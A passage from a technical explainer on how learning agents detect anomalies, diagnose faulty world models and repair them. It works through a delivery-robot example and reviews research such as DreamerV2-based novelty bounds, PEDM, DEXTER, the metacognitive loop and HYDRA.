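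Monitoring more quantities produces more false alarms. If the robot checks 20 independent quantities on each trip, each with a false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, about 5 per cent of normal trips, or two a day, will raise at least one alarm. Checking more often has a similar effect. Domberg and Schildbach's model car takes 20 steps a second, or 72,000 an hour, and at 0.27 per cent it would have about 194 false alarms an hour. Neighbouring steps are so similar, though, that the false alarms would come in clusters, and there would be fewer separate incidents.

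How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If the robot just times its next trip more carefully, 27 false alarms in 10,000 trips do almost no harm. But if each one brings a technician to the corridor, the technician will soon stop responding to them.

### Learned world models as detectors

The trip time gives the robot only one check per trip, at the end. A learned world model can predict every sensor reading many times a second, so a slipping wheel can produce a large residual within the first metre. The model is usually a neural network trained to predict the next observation from earlier observations and actions. Its designers don't have to write down how friction or doors work, but they must decide how large a prediction error should count as an anomaly.

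*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs no hand-set threshold. The test uses DreamerV2, a world model with a memory, m, that summarises past observations and actions. The model combines m with the current camera image, x, to compute probabilities for c, a compressed description of the present situation.

The test measures differences between sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

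KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same, and grows as Q becomes a worse substitute for P. It is never negative. The test treats an observation as normal as long as

KL[p(c | m, x) ‖ p(c | m)] ≤ KL[p(c | m, x) ‖ p(c | m<sub>0</sub>)] − KL[p(c | m, x) ‖ p(c | m<sub>0</sub>, x)]

where m<sub>0</sub> is an empty memory. Every term compares the model's full description of the situation, which uses both memory and image, with a description that lacks something:

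- KL[p(c | m, x) ‖ p(c | m)] leaves out the image. It is the surprise, meaning how far the image changes what the model predicted from memory.
- KL[p(c | m, x) ‖ p(c | m<sub>0</sub>)] leaves out both the memory and the image.
- KL[p(c | m, x) ‖ p(c | m<sub>0</sub>, x)] leaves out only the memory.

The right-hand side therefore measures how much the image helps a model without memory. In a familiar situation, a trained model should predict well from memory, so the surprise should be smaller than this amount.

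Suppose the delivery robot has just pressed the button that opens the corridor door, and c has only two values, "open" and "shut". From memory alone, the model gives a 98 per cent probability that the door is open. With neither memory nor image it gives 50 per cent. The image alone gives 85 per cent to whatever the door is really doing, and image and memory together give 95 per cent. With these invented numbers, the terms are:

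| | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (image left out) | 0.02 | 3.52 |
| Memory and image left out | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Memory left out | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit (0.49 − 0.05) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes |

An alarm can also occur because the right-hand side falls below zero. This happens when an image is so strange that a model without memory ends up further from the full description with the image than without it. Any such image counts as novel, because the surprise cannot be negative.

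A designer can set the threshold of a cumulative sum from normal data alone, by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. Zollicoffer and colleagues are therefore only partly right that choosing a threshold by hand requires some idea of how large the anomalies will be, which nobody has if the changes are truly unforeseen. Their method has no hand-set threshold, so the designer can't accept a longer delay in return for fewer false alarms. The mathematical case for their bound assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero and that the model is correct about the normal world. Real models only approach these conditions, so the case for the method rests mainly on its experiments.

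In experiments by Zollicoffer and colleagues, agents learned tasks in small grid worlds, Atari games and simulations of moving bodies. The researchers then changed the environments, for example by making the cars invisible in a road-crossing game, and recorded how many steps passed before an alarm. They compared their bound with two other detectors. RIQN uses several networks to predict each feature of the next observation, and applies a cumulative sum to the errors. PP-Mare compares the image the world model predicts before receiving the real one with the image it reconstructs afterwards. Both need thresholds, which the experimenters tuned for each environment.

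The bound's false alarm rate was 1 per cent or less in every unchanged environment. RIQN's averaged 31 per cent in the Atari games and 28 per cent in the simulated bodies. The bound also usually detected changes faster in the games. When the floors changed places in Kangaroo, a climbing game, the bound detected the change after 9.9 steps on average, PP-Mare after 85 and RIQN after 166.

The bound did worse on some changes to physical forces. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the bound took about 52 steps to detect small disturbances, while RIQN took only 6. But RIQN's false alarm rate on that task was as high as 68 per cent, and a detector that raises many false alarms will often raise one soon after a change by luck. A detector that raised an alarm at random on one step in ten would "detect" every change after about 10 steps on average. When the joints of a simulated four-legged robot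 became stiffer or looser, the bound took 90 to 113 steps, and its scores distinguished changed steps from normal ones hardly better than chance.

The bound can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. In one grid world, the agent had learned to walk from left to right and had never seen the far side of a door. When it later saw that side, the model flagged the view as novel, although the agent could have seen it at any time during training. Detection accuracy was 49 per cent, and rose to 91 per cent when the agent had trained from both sides. A large surprise can therefore result from the agent's lack of experience as well as from a change in the world. The next step, finding the deficient model, has to distinguish this lack of experience from ordinary noise.

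### How an average can hide a fault

Domberg and Schildbach use a simpler test, a three-standard-deviation rule with a running mean, with a later version of the same kind of world model. The running mean can absorb slow drift. Their program can complete each residual only after all 15 predicted steps have passed, which takes three quarters of a second on the model car.

Besides the walking figure with a damaged joint, they tested a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged industrial robot. They cut the top speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third, and the robot began to trip and sometimes fell. The program detected the change from the drop in reward. For the car, they first took a model and driving policy trained only in simulation and transferred them to the real vehicle. The observation residual rose immediately, and the reward fell soon afterwards as the car drove jerkily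 and eventually crashed. In this case, monitoring the model's predictions gave an earlier warning than monitoring performance.

The socks on the rear wheels, by contrast, reduced the reward but hardly moved the averaged observation residual, despite the peak in the error for angular velocity. Averaging can hide such a peak. Suppose the residual averages ten independent errors with the same standard deviation, and one of them rises by 5 standard deviations. The average rises by only half of a single error's standard deviation. Because random errors partly cancel in an average, its own standard deviation is about 0.32 of a single error's. The rise is therefore about 1.6 of the average's standard deviations, and a three-deviation rule will probably miss it.

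Checking the ten variables separately would reveal the fault, but it would also raise the false alarm rate from 0.27 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. A limit of 3.6 standard deviations for each variable would bring the total rate back to 0.27 per cent, and a rise of 5 standard deviations would still be well above that limit. Separate checks are therefore much better at detecting a fault in one variable, even with the higher limit needed to offset the extra false alarms.

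Averages are more useful when a change affects everything slightly. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) observed that changes to the whole environment often produced small errors in many variables, while local changes produced errors concentrated in a few. When they tripled the gear ratio of a simulated robot arm's elbow, the largest mismatch was in the elbow's rotational velocity, and the root of the arm showed little or no change. They suggested monitoring individual variables or groups of them where the overall error is not specific enough. The later program also monitors the reward, which gives it a second way to detect the socks.

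Domberg and Schildbach show in experiments that an alarm can start useful retraining. They describe detection as quick but don't give the delay in steps. They also give no false alarm rate, so their results don't show how often the program would retrain a healthy robot.

### How the choice of changes decides the winner

Detectors for learning agents have repeatedly done well on changes their designers chose but poorly on changes other people chose. RIQN, one such detector, first did well in tests that added errors to an agent's sensor readings. Haider, Roscher and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) that such tests leave the world itself unchanged. They altered the physics of four simulated tasks at a random moment in each run, for example by making the agent's body heavier, multiplying its actions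 by a constant or pushing on one of its limbs.

They also introduced a detector, PEDM, with five neural networks that each predict a bell curve for every variable in the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible outcomes from each network and compares all 1,000 with what happened. In all their test scenarios, the smallest of the 1,000 errors worked best as the anomaly score, because one accurate prediction is enough to show that the outcome was foreseeable.

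Haider and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed step has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal step, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For severe changes, PEDM scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on the four tasks, and RIQN between 0.42 and 0.67. For changes of about 1 per cent, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, which Haider and colleagues consider acceptable because such small changes hardly affected the agent's reward. PEDM also scored much lower on gradually drifting sensors than on other sensor faults, with an AUC of 0.57 on one task.

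A year later, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, chose changes that unfold over time. They pointed out that dust on a camera lens produces a series of similar errors, whereas most tests used errors that were independent from one step to the next. Their agents received noise from the beginning, and at the moment of change only its pattern altered:

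noise<sub>t</sub> = φ × noise<sub>t−1</sub> + a new random error

Before the change, φ was zero, so each error was independent of the others. Afterwards, each error partly repeated an earlier one. A detector that examines one step at a time has little evidence of this change, because each individual error is still ordinary in size.

On average, PEDM scored 0.51 on a plain series of such noise and 0.59 when the noise affected an agent's observations. DEXTER, the alternative Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the two versions of the plain series. It calculates statistics over the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and how strongly successive values resemble each other, and measures how easily these statistics can be separated from those of normal steps.

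When Nasvytis and colleagues tested both methods on Haider and colleagues' severe changes, the ranking reversed. On the cart and pole, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.0, and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. Neither result is surprising, because a sudden strong push makes the very next prediction wrong, while a change of pattern becomes visible only over several steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

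Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their bound with RIQN and with a variant of their own method, but not with PEDM or DEXTER. PEDM had already outperformed RIQN on changes to physical forces, so the comparison does not show that the bound is the best available detector of such changes.

### Testing a detector

A useful test reports the false alarm rate and the detection delay at the same setting. AUC cannot replace them because it summarises performance across all thresholds, and a working robot has to use one. In Nasvytis and colleagues' tests on a simulated reaching arm, PEDM had an AUC of 0.95 when the agent's actions were strongly magnified. But when they applied a cumulative sum to its scores, the average time to an alarm was 197 steps in runs of about 200, so the detector hardly ever raised one.

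Choosing the threshold is difficult because the designer has only normal data. Haider and colleagues tried setting it to the average error and to the largest error from a set of normal runs. The largest error worked better on three tasks and the average on the fourth. They attribute the exception to the fourth task's longer runs, which contain more extreme peaks and so push the largest error too high.

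Nasvytis and colleagues' method avoids this. They calculated the cumulative sum on normal runs, recorded its highest value in each, and set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of the runs exceeded it. The delivery robot could do the same with days instead of runs. It would not have to assume that trip times follow a bell curve, and the data would already include lunchtime queues. But the robot would need to keep the allowance k. Nasvytis and colleagues subtract only the average score, which is adequate over 200 steps, but over months a sum without an allowance would drift past almost any threshold.

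Low false alarm rates take a long time to confirm. If a detector raises no alarms in n independent normal checks, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A robot that makes 40 trips a day would need about 1,100 trips without an alarm, or 28 days' work, to show that the rate is below 0.27 per cent. The tester should also say whether the rate is per trip or per day, because a false alarm on 1 per cent of trips is much more frequent than one on 1 per cent of days.

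An evaluation needs to count missed changes separately from detection delays. Nasvytis and colleagues record a miss as a delay equal to the length of the run. If runs last 200 steps, an average delay of 100 could therefore mean that the detector always takes 100 steps, or that it detects half the changes immediately and misses the rest. The two cases would call for different precautions in a corridor with people in it.

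Finally, the tester has to choose the changes, which for the delivery robot could include a sudden 15-second delay, a lasting 5-second slowdown, tyre wear, and sensor errors that are similar from one trip to the next. Some changes should remain unknown to the designer until the detector is finished, because a detector tuned on them would not be tested on unforeseen events. The test should also include unfamiliar but harmless conditions, such as the first delivery in the opposite direction. An alarm on that trip is false if the purpose is to find faults, but correct if the purpose is to find gaps in the robot's experience, so the tester must decide on the purpose before calculating the false alarm rate.

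## Finding out which model is deficient

An alarm shows that prediction and observation disagree, but not why. The robot must first rule out ordinary noise and then find observations that distinguish the remaining causes.

### Separating noise from missing knowledge

Irreducible noise is variation that the agent cannot predict from anything it can observe. The delivery robot's trip times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. Some of that variation may be noise, and the rest may depend on things the robot could learn.

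Repeated trials are the simplest check because chance delays average out. The average time of n independent trips has a standard deviation of 5/√n seconds. Over 16 trips this is 1.25 seconds, so the extra 5 seconds from a new carpet would be easy to detect.

An average can't reveal errors that cancel out. Suppose morning trips take 63 seconds on average and afternoon trips 57, with equal numbers of each. The overall average is still 60, but the residuals have a pattern. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts:

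total variance = average variance within the groups + variance between the group averages

Here the total variance of 25 is the sum of 16, which remains when the robot takes the time of day into account, and 9, which the time of day explains. The standard deviation therefore falls from 5 seconds to 4, and more than a third of the variance the robot had treated as noise came from missing knowledge. The robot should confirm any such pattern on new trips, because if it sorts old trips in enough ways, some groups will differ by chance.

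Disagreement between several models shows where the robot lacks experience. Suppose it trains five models on different samples of its trips. For a parcel of 4 kilograms, a familiar weight, they predict 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 seconds. For 10 kilograms, which it has never carried, they predict 58, 63, 69, 74 and 81. Each model also estimates a standard deviation of 5 seconds for individual trips. The total uncertainty is then

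total variance = average variance the models predict + variance of their predictions

For the light parcel this is 25 + 0.4, and for the heavy one 25 + 65.2. The robot can reduce the 65.2, but not the 25, by carrying some heavy parcels. This method does not help with a variable that all five models leave out. If none of them includes wet floors, they will all predict about 60 seconds for a freshly mopped corridor.

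Researchers often reward a curious agent for going where its predictions are poor, which normally makes it explore. But if a television nearby shows random pictures, the agent's prediction error never falls, and it may stay in front of the screen indefinitely. Researchers call this extreme case of noise the "noisy TV" problem.

The delivery robot could meet the same problem in a lobby where a screen shows one of two advertisements at random. It will guess wrong half the time on the first day and on the hundredth. Whether the error falls with experience is a better guide than its size. On the new carpet, the error shrinks once the robot has re-estimated the friction. Disagreement between models also helps, because the predictions of all five will converge on a 50 per cent chance for each advertisement. The predictions will then match, even though the guesses are no better.

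However, an error that does not fall may have a cause other than noise. The advertisements may follow a timetable that the robot cannot access, or its model may be too simple to learn their order. The robot can conclude only that its present sensors and models are not improving the prediction. That is a good reason to stop studying the screen, but the robot should try again if it gets a new sensor.

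### Choosing a test

Suppose the 75-second trips have continued long enough to rule out chance. The robot considers three causes and uses past experience to give each a probability: 0.5 for slipping wheels, 0.3 for a partly blocked corridor, and 0.2 for a fault that makes its clock run fast.

It then makes a delivery along a second corridor, which is also slow. Slipping wheels and a faulty clock go wherever the robot goes, so each would make the second corridor slow with probability 0.9. An obstruction in the first corridor would not affect the second, which would be slow for some other reason with probability 0.1. To update its probabilities, the robot multiplies each by the probability of the result under that cause, then divides by the total:

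| Cause | Before the test | Probability of a slow second corridor | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel slip | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Blocked corridor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Clock fault | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

A blocked corridor is now an unlikely cause, but the odds of wheel slip over a clock fault are still 5 to 2, because both predicted the same result. Testing a third corridor wouldn't change those odds either. The robot needs a test for which the two causes predict different results, such as timing a trip with an outside clock.

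A standard way to compare tests is to calculate how much each should reduce the robot's uncertainty, which for causes with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The robot began with 1.49 bits of uncertainty and has 1.09 left. Trying a third corridor would remove 0.11 bits on average, while a comparison with the outside clock would remove 0.72 if it gives the right answer 98 times in 100. The clock comparison would also have been the better first test, removing an expected 0.60 bits compared with 0.46 for the second corridor. But the robot may have had a parcel to deliver along the second corridor anyway, in which case that test required no extra trip.

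If both clocks show 75 seconds, the probability of wheel slip rises to 93 per cent and the probability of a clock fault falls below 1 per cent. If the outside clock shows 60 seconds instead, the probability of a clock fault rises to 95 per cent. The robot should then not change its world model, because the trips were not slow.

### Note, assess and guide

An agent can sometimes respond usefully without an exact diagnosis. This is the idea behind the metacognitive loop, which adds a general self-monitoring module to an existing AI system. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) describe a module that notes a failed expectation, assesses the problem and the available responses, and guides the system in carrying out one of those responses.

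One example is a driverless vehicle in a DARPA race. It ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect and kept trying to drive forward until its operators shut it down. An expectation that driving would move it forward would have revealed the problem. The vehicle could then have stopped and called for help without working out that there was a fence.

Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, in *The Metacognitive Loop*, argue that the ways in which systems fail belong to a fairly small number of general types. Their module represents them in three linked networks. This table adds examples for the delivery robot:

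| Network | Contents | Examples for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | Kinds of failed expectation | Late arrival, missing reward |
| Failures | General causes | Faulty sensor, outdated model |
| Responses | General remedies | Try again, check equipment, ask for help, retrain |

The links are probabilistic, so a late arrival makes several failures more likely, and each of these makes certain responses more promising. Haidarian and colleagues explain that the module considers failures before responses because one indication can point to several failures, and some failures become plausible only when several indications occur together. The module then weighs each response's chance of success against the resources it requires.

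If the response does not work, the module treats this as new evidence and repeats the diagnosis. Suppose the robot is 93 per cent sure of wheel slip and cleans its wheels, which cures slipping four times in five. If the next trip is just as slow, the probability of wheel slip falls to about 73 per cent, and the robot should take the other causes more seriously. One of Haidarian and colleagues' dialogue systems repeats its question when a user doesn't answer. If there is still no reply, it asks whether everything is all right, and eventually it stops expecting an answer.

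The module can also compare past failures with past successes. In Bolo, a tank game, the computer player had no plan for hostile gun emplacements called pillboxes, and one destroyed its tank at their first encounter. The module found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It had no information about which action would reduce the armour, so it tried its actions, starting with those that seemed most likely to work, until it found that firing at a pillbox reduced its armour.

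Because the types are general, the same module can serve a robot, a game player and a dialogue system. But a diagnosis of "faulty sensor" does not identify which sensor, and the designer still has to connect "check equipment" to particular checks. Haidarian and colleagues believe that their types cover nearly every anomaly a system might face, but their pilot studies show only that the approach can work in several settings.

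### The 2006 experiment

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on a program that uses Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards. For each situation s and action a, the program stores a value, Q(s, a), which estimates the reward that will follow. After each action it adjusts this value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max<sub>b</sub> Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action b available there. The discount γ, which was 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is a residual, the difference between the new estimate and the old one. Each update moved the old estimate halfway to the new one (α = 0.5). The program also made a random move 5 per cent of the time to explore.

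The program moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards, and the program continued for another 10,000 moves. They tested 22 changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured performance as the average reward per move divided by the best possible average.

They estimated the size of each change with the formula

D = T/16 + 3V<sub>+</sub> + V<sub>−</sub>

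where T is the number of squares from which the best direction changes, V<sub>+</sub> the number of penalties that become rewards, and V<sub>−</sub> the number of rewards that become penalties. If rewards of 19 and 21 change places, D is 0, because the best routes stay the same. If a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10 change places, D is 8. New rewards have the largest weight because the program has learned to avoid that corner and will find the reward only by accident. Without the loop, the program did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between D and performance.

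Anderson and colleagues compared this standard program with five versions that responded after three failed expectations:

| Version | Response | Performance over all moves after the change | Performance over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple loop | Discard everything learned | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive loop | The same, but with more kinds of expectation | 0.546 | 0.64 |
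| Steady exploration | Move at random 80 per cent of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Declining exploration | Start at 80 per cent and return gradually to 5 | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated loop | Choose a response by estimated seriousness | 0.567 | – |

The simple loop monitored only the size of rewards. It did much better than the standard program after large changes but slightly worse after small ones. When the rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, for example, it discarded routes that were still good. The sensitive loop also monitored the time between rewards and the average reward per move. It reacted faster to large changes but also reacted to minor problems, and in some runs it started again three or four times. Extra exploration reduced performance at first but led to the best results by the end, so the ranking depends on how long the program has to recover.

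The sophisticated loop scored each failed expectation for seriousness. If three scores totalled more than seven, it discarded what the program had learned. Otherwise it temporarily increased exploration, with larger increases for higher totals. It then waited 2,000 moves before responding again.

Its average was only 7 per cent higher than the standard program's, and a set with more small changes would have favoured the standard program. After some large changes the sophisticated loop did worse than the sensitive one, because the program had avoided the corner that would have shown how serious the change was. Anderson and colleagues suggest sending the program to particular squares after an alarm, which would be a diagnostic test like the robot's use of an outside clock.

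The experiment shows the benefit of judging how serious a problem is, which requires less than finding its cause. Anderson and colleagues particularly emphasise noticing that something is wrong, since an agent that has noticed can at least ask for help. Recent evidence suggests that diagnosis can be harder than noticing. Singh and colleagues gave language-model agents computer tasks in which they had secretly changed something the usual solution relied on. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5 per cent and Grok 4.20 in only 55.3 per cent. These figures come from a judge that was itself based on GPT-5.5. In a separate result that does not depend on that judge, seven models recovered an average of 72 per cent of their lost performance when the researchers told them what had changed.

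### HYDRA's search for the wrong number

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, which attempts a more exact diagnosis by searching for the value in its world model that needs to change. Its world models are written in PDDL+, a language for describing actions, events and continuous processes such as a ball falling. Gravity and bouncing are separate parts of such a model, so the agent can correct one without relearning the other.

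HYDRA has three monitors:

- The object monitor raises an alarm when the agent observes a type of object that is not in its model, or one that its image classifier cannot identify with confidence.
- The plan monitor simulates the agent's plan and compares the predicted states with those that occurred.
- The reward monitor uses a neural network, trained on normal play, to predict the reward for each action and compares it with the actual reward.

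The plan monitor calculates an inconsistency score:

C = (1/n) Σ γ<sup>i</sup> ‖observed state<sub>i</sub> − predicted state<sub>i</sub>‖

The bars stand for the distance between the two states, and n is the number of states. Small errors accumulate during a simulation, so the discount γ is less than 1 to make later differences count for less. A score above a threshold set for each environment triggers a repair.

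Suppose the delivery robot's corridor is 60 metres long and the model predicts a speed of 1 metre per second. After 15, 30 and 45 seconds, the robot should have travelled 15, 30 and 45 metres, but wall markers show that it has travelled 12, 24 and 36. With γ = 0.9, the inconsistency is (0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 9) / 3 = 4.7.

HYDRA now changes one value at a time by a fixed step and simulates the same plan again. Lowering the speed to 0.9 reduces the inconsistency to 2.4, and a speed of 0.8 reduces it to zero. The search extends the most promising repairs first, judging them by a combination of inconsistency and number of steps, so it favours small repairs. It stops when the inconsistency falls below the threshold.

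The number of possible repairs grows quickly with the number of steps. In one test environment, HYDRA could raise or lower 14 values, which gives 28 choices at each step. There are about ten trillion possible sequences of nine steps, although many differ only in their order. Mohan and colleagues therefore also use a focused search, in which every step of a repair is the same. This leaves only 28 × 9 = 252 repairs of up to nine steps, but each can correct only one value.

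### HYDRA's tests

Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in three simulated environments. In CartPole++, the agent pushes a cart in four directions to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. In ScienceBirds, a version of Angry Birds, it launches birds at pigs hidden in structures. In PogoStick, which is based on Minecraft, it gathers and trades materials to make a pogo stick.

All the tests used a set-up called single persistent novelty. The agent starts in the normal environment. After a number of episodes that the agent doesn't know in advance, the experimenters introduce one change between episodes, and it lasts until the trial ends. This simplifies diagnosis, because every observation after the change has the same explanation. The set-up doesn't cover wet floors that dry within an hour, gradual tyre wear or simultaneous faults.

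On ScienceBirds, Mohan and colleagues measured how well the reward monitor distinguished changed levels from normal ones. They give the results as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Change in ScienceBirds | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gravity stops affecting birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly strengthens nearby pigs | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
| A radioactive area kills birds | 0.764 |
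| A blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| New polystyrene block | 0.536 |
| New orange bird | 0.536 |
| A new object teleports birds | 0.530 |
| A storm pushes birds | 0.528 |

The reward monitor was therefore almost useless for the last five changes. The object monitor is meant to catch new objects, and Mohan and colleagues report that it detected them perfectly in six types of level. But they also write that it classified the orange bird as an ordinary red one. Neither monitor detected that bird, although the agent could still play the level. Mohan and colleagues report no success at detecting the storm, or a wind that moves the player in PogoStick.

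HYDRA's best result came when the cart in CartPole++ became ten times heavier. Its performance fell to about 40 per cent of the maximum and recovered to nearly 100 per cent in as few as six episodes. One repair changed the cart's mass in the model from 1 to 10, exactly the right value, which an engineer could check by weighing the cart.

A neural network that continued to learn fell to about 20 per cent after the same change and recovered only to about 40 per cent. Mohan and colleagues write that this took 300 episodes, which is impossible because the trials they describe had only 200. HYDRA still clearly recovered much faster, but its designers had given it an advantage by including the cart's mass among the values it could adjust.

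Other results were less clear. HYDRA recovered much of its performance when the pole's length changed. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 20 did no harm, but HYDRA never recovered from a gravity of −40, probably because no strategy could control the cart. In ScienceBirds, it had recovered from an increase in gravity by the 28th of 30 episodes, but the time it took to find a useful repair varied widely across the five trials.

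In PogoStick, each tree produced ten logs instead of the previous two. HYDRA changed the number in its model from two to only three, but its average score still rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. A better score after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the model is now correct.

All these repairs changed numbers that were already in the model. Mohan and colleagues claim in their summary table that they successfully adapted to other kinds of change, such as new interactions between objects, but they describe no experiments on those adaptations.

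### Finding where a model fails

A model can also be accurate in most situations and wrong in a few. Mendoza (2017), in *Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction*, describes how robots can search for those situations and correct their models there. These regions of inaccuracy can be parts of a building, or ranges of speeds or turning angles. Using this method, CoBots, a group of mobile service robots, detected that they were moving incorrectly in particular areas of a building and that their wheels were beginning to fail on turns.

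If a robot slips in one place whatever it is doing, the floor is the likely cause, but if it slips on turns wherever it is, the wheels are more likely.

Some of these errors are too small to detect from a single observation. Mendoza, Simmons and Veloso therefore pool observations within regions that a few numbers can define, as a centre and radius define a circle (*Detection and correction of subtle context-dependent robot model inaccuracies using parametric regions*). One simple score for a region is √n times the average standardised residual of its n observations. If the model is correct and the observations are independent, this score has a standard deviation of 1.

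Suppose the delivery robot records one residual per metre on eight trips down its 60-metre corridor. The floor is slippery in a 2-metre stretch beside the kitchen, where residuals average 1. Elsewhere they average zero:

| Region | Observations | Average residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corridor | 480 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| 4 metres, including the slippery stretch | 32 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| The slippery 2 metres | 16 | 1 | 4.0 |
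| Half the slippery stretch | 8 | 1 | 2.8 |

Averaging over the whole corridor hides the fault. A search that moves the region's boundaries to raise the score tends to find the right 2 metres. But it needs a stricter threshold than a single check, because examining many regions produces more false alarms.

The search becomes harder when the robot records more variables. Ten variables, each divided into five ranges, have almost 10 million combinations, but only 1,125 if the variables are taken two at a time. *Detection of Subtle Context-Dependent Model Inaccuracies in High-Dimensional Robot Domains* (Mendoza, Simmons and Veloso, 2016) searches projections that include only a few variables at once. In two robot domains, this made existing region-finding methods significantly better at detecting errors. However, a fault that occurs only when the floor is wet, the parcel is heavy and the turn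 is sharp may be too faint to detect in any pair of variables.

The same approach can model other agents. Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015) applied it to robot soccer in *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes*. Their monitor looked for situations in which opponents intercepted passes more or less often than predicted. The robot can use this information to choose better passes even if it never learns why the opponents behave differently in those situations.

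### Several repairs can fit the same data

In the HYDRA example, a lower speed explained the robot's positions perfectly, but a clock that runs 25 per cent fast would explain them equally well. When that clock shows 15 seconds, only 12 have passed, and a healthy robot will have travelled 12 metres. The two repairs predict the same position at every marker, so no amount of data from such trips can distinguish them. The robot needs the outside clock, or another observation for which the two repairs predict different results.

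A preference for small repairs does not help choose between these explanations, because each changes only one value. Small repairs can also be wrong. If new carpet and heavier parcels arrive in the same week, a single large increase in friction may fit the trip times, but the robot will then overestimate the time for its next trip without a parcel.

Ambiguity also affects models made of logical rules. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, by Lin, Grastien and Bercher, studies how to repair a planning model that rejects a plan known to work. Suppose an operator shows that the delivery robot can swipe its badge and then drive through the corridor door. The robot's model requires the door to be open but lacks the rule that swiping opens it. One repair adds this effect to the swipe. Another removes the requirement that the door be open. Both make the plan valid, but with the second the robot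 may drive into closed doors. An example of a plan that fails, such as driving at the door without swiping, would rule out the second repair, as would checking whether the door opens after a swipe.

### Causes missing from the list

The robot's 93 per cent confidence in wheel slip assumed that the cause was one of three. If the real cause were the software update that makes the planner pause at every metre, both corridors would be slow and both clocks would agree, so the tests would still point to wheel slip. The planner fault was not on the list, so its probability started at zero, and multiplying zero by the likelihood of new evidence always gives zero. The robot could reserve some probability for "none of these", but it would still have to guess how likely each test result is under an unknown cause.

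Searching over known parts of a model has the same limit. A HYDRA-style search on the wet floor might reduce the robot's grip value, which would improve its predictions that morning. When the floor dries, the value will be too low, and the search will raise it again. Repeated repairs in opposite directions suggest that the value depends on something the model leaves out.

The region search can help if the robot has recorded a related variable, such as the time of day. The search might find that the model fails between seven and eight in the morning, which would let the robot allow for the cleaners without representing water. But if the cleaners come at irregular times, no region of place and time will fit the failures well.

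Mohan and colleagues hope to extend HYDRA so that it can add and remove conditions, effects and whole processes. It could then represent a storm or a slippery floor by combining terms it already has, but the search would be far larger. A robot with no measurement related to moisture still could not predict which floors are slippery without a new sensor or someone to tell it when a floor has been cleaned.

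## Responding to side effects, harmful and useful

Suppose the delivery robot leaves muddy tracks on the freshly mopped floor. The tracks were not part of its goal, and its world model does not include them. They are a nuisance, but they are also evidence that the model omits the fact that dirty wheels mark wet floors. Side effects can also be welcome. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines them as changes in the real world, harmful or not, and points out that an inaccurate model can fail to predict them.

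### Deciding whether the agent caused it

The tracks could have come from the robot, a cleaner's trolley or somebody's shoes. The robot can learn about its own actions only from effects it caused.

Animals face a similar problem, which *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) traces to the work of von Holst. The same receptors in your skin and joints respond whether you shake a branch or the wind shakes a branch you are holding. According to one theory, the nervous system distinguishes the two with a forward model, which uses a copy of the command sent to the muscles to predict the sensations that the movement will cause. The nervous system then compares this prediction with the actual sensations and attributes any difference to the outside world.

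Experiments on flies support the theory. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns its body to compensate for the apparent motion. It does not compensate when it turns of its own accord in a stationary cylinder, although the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way. But if the experimenter rotates the fly's head 180 degrees, the fly spins when it moves, because its correction now goes in the wrong direction.

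This comparison requires a forward model that contains only the agent's own effects. Such a model is hard to learn because the agent always experiences its own effects mixed with outside ones. Wilkins and Stathis give the example of a two-legged robot that learned its forward model on flat ground. The model included the effect of gravity as if the robot had caused it. That does no harm on Earth, but the robot would fail to stabilise itself on Mars.

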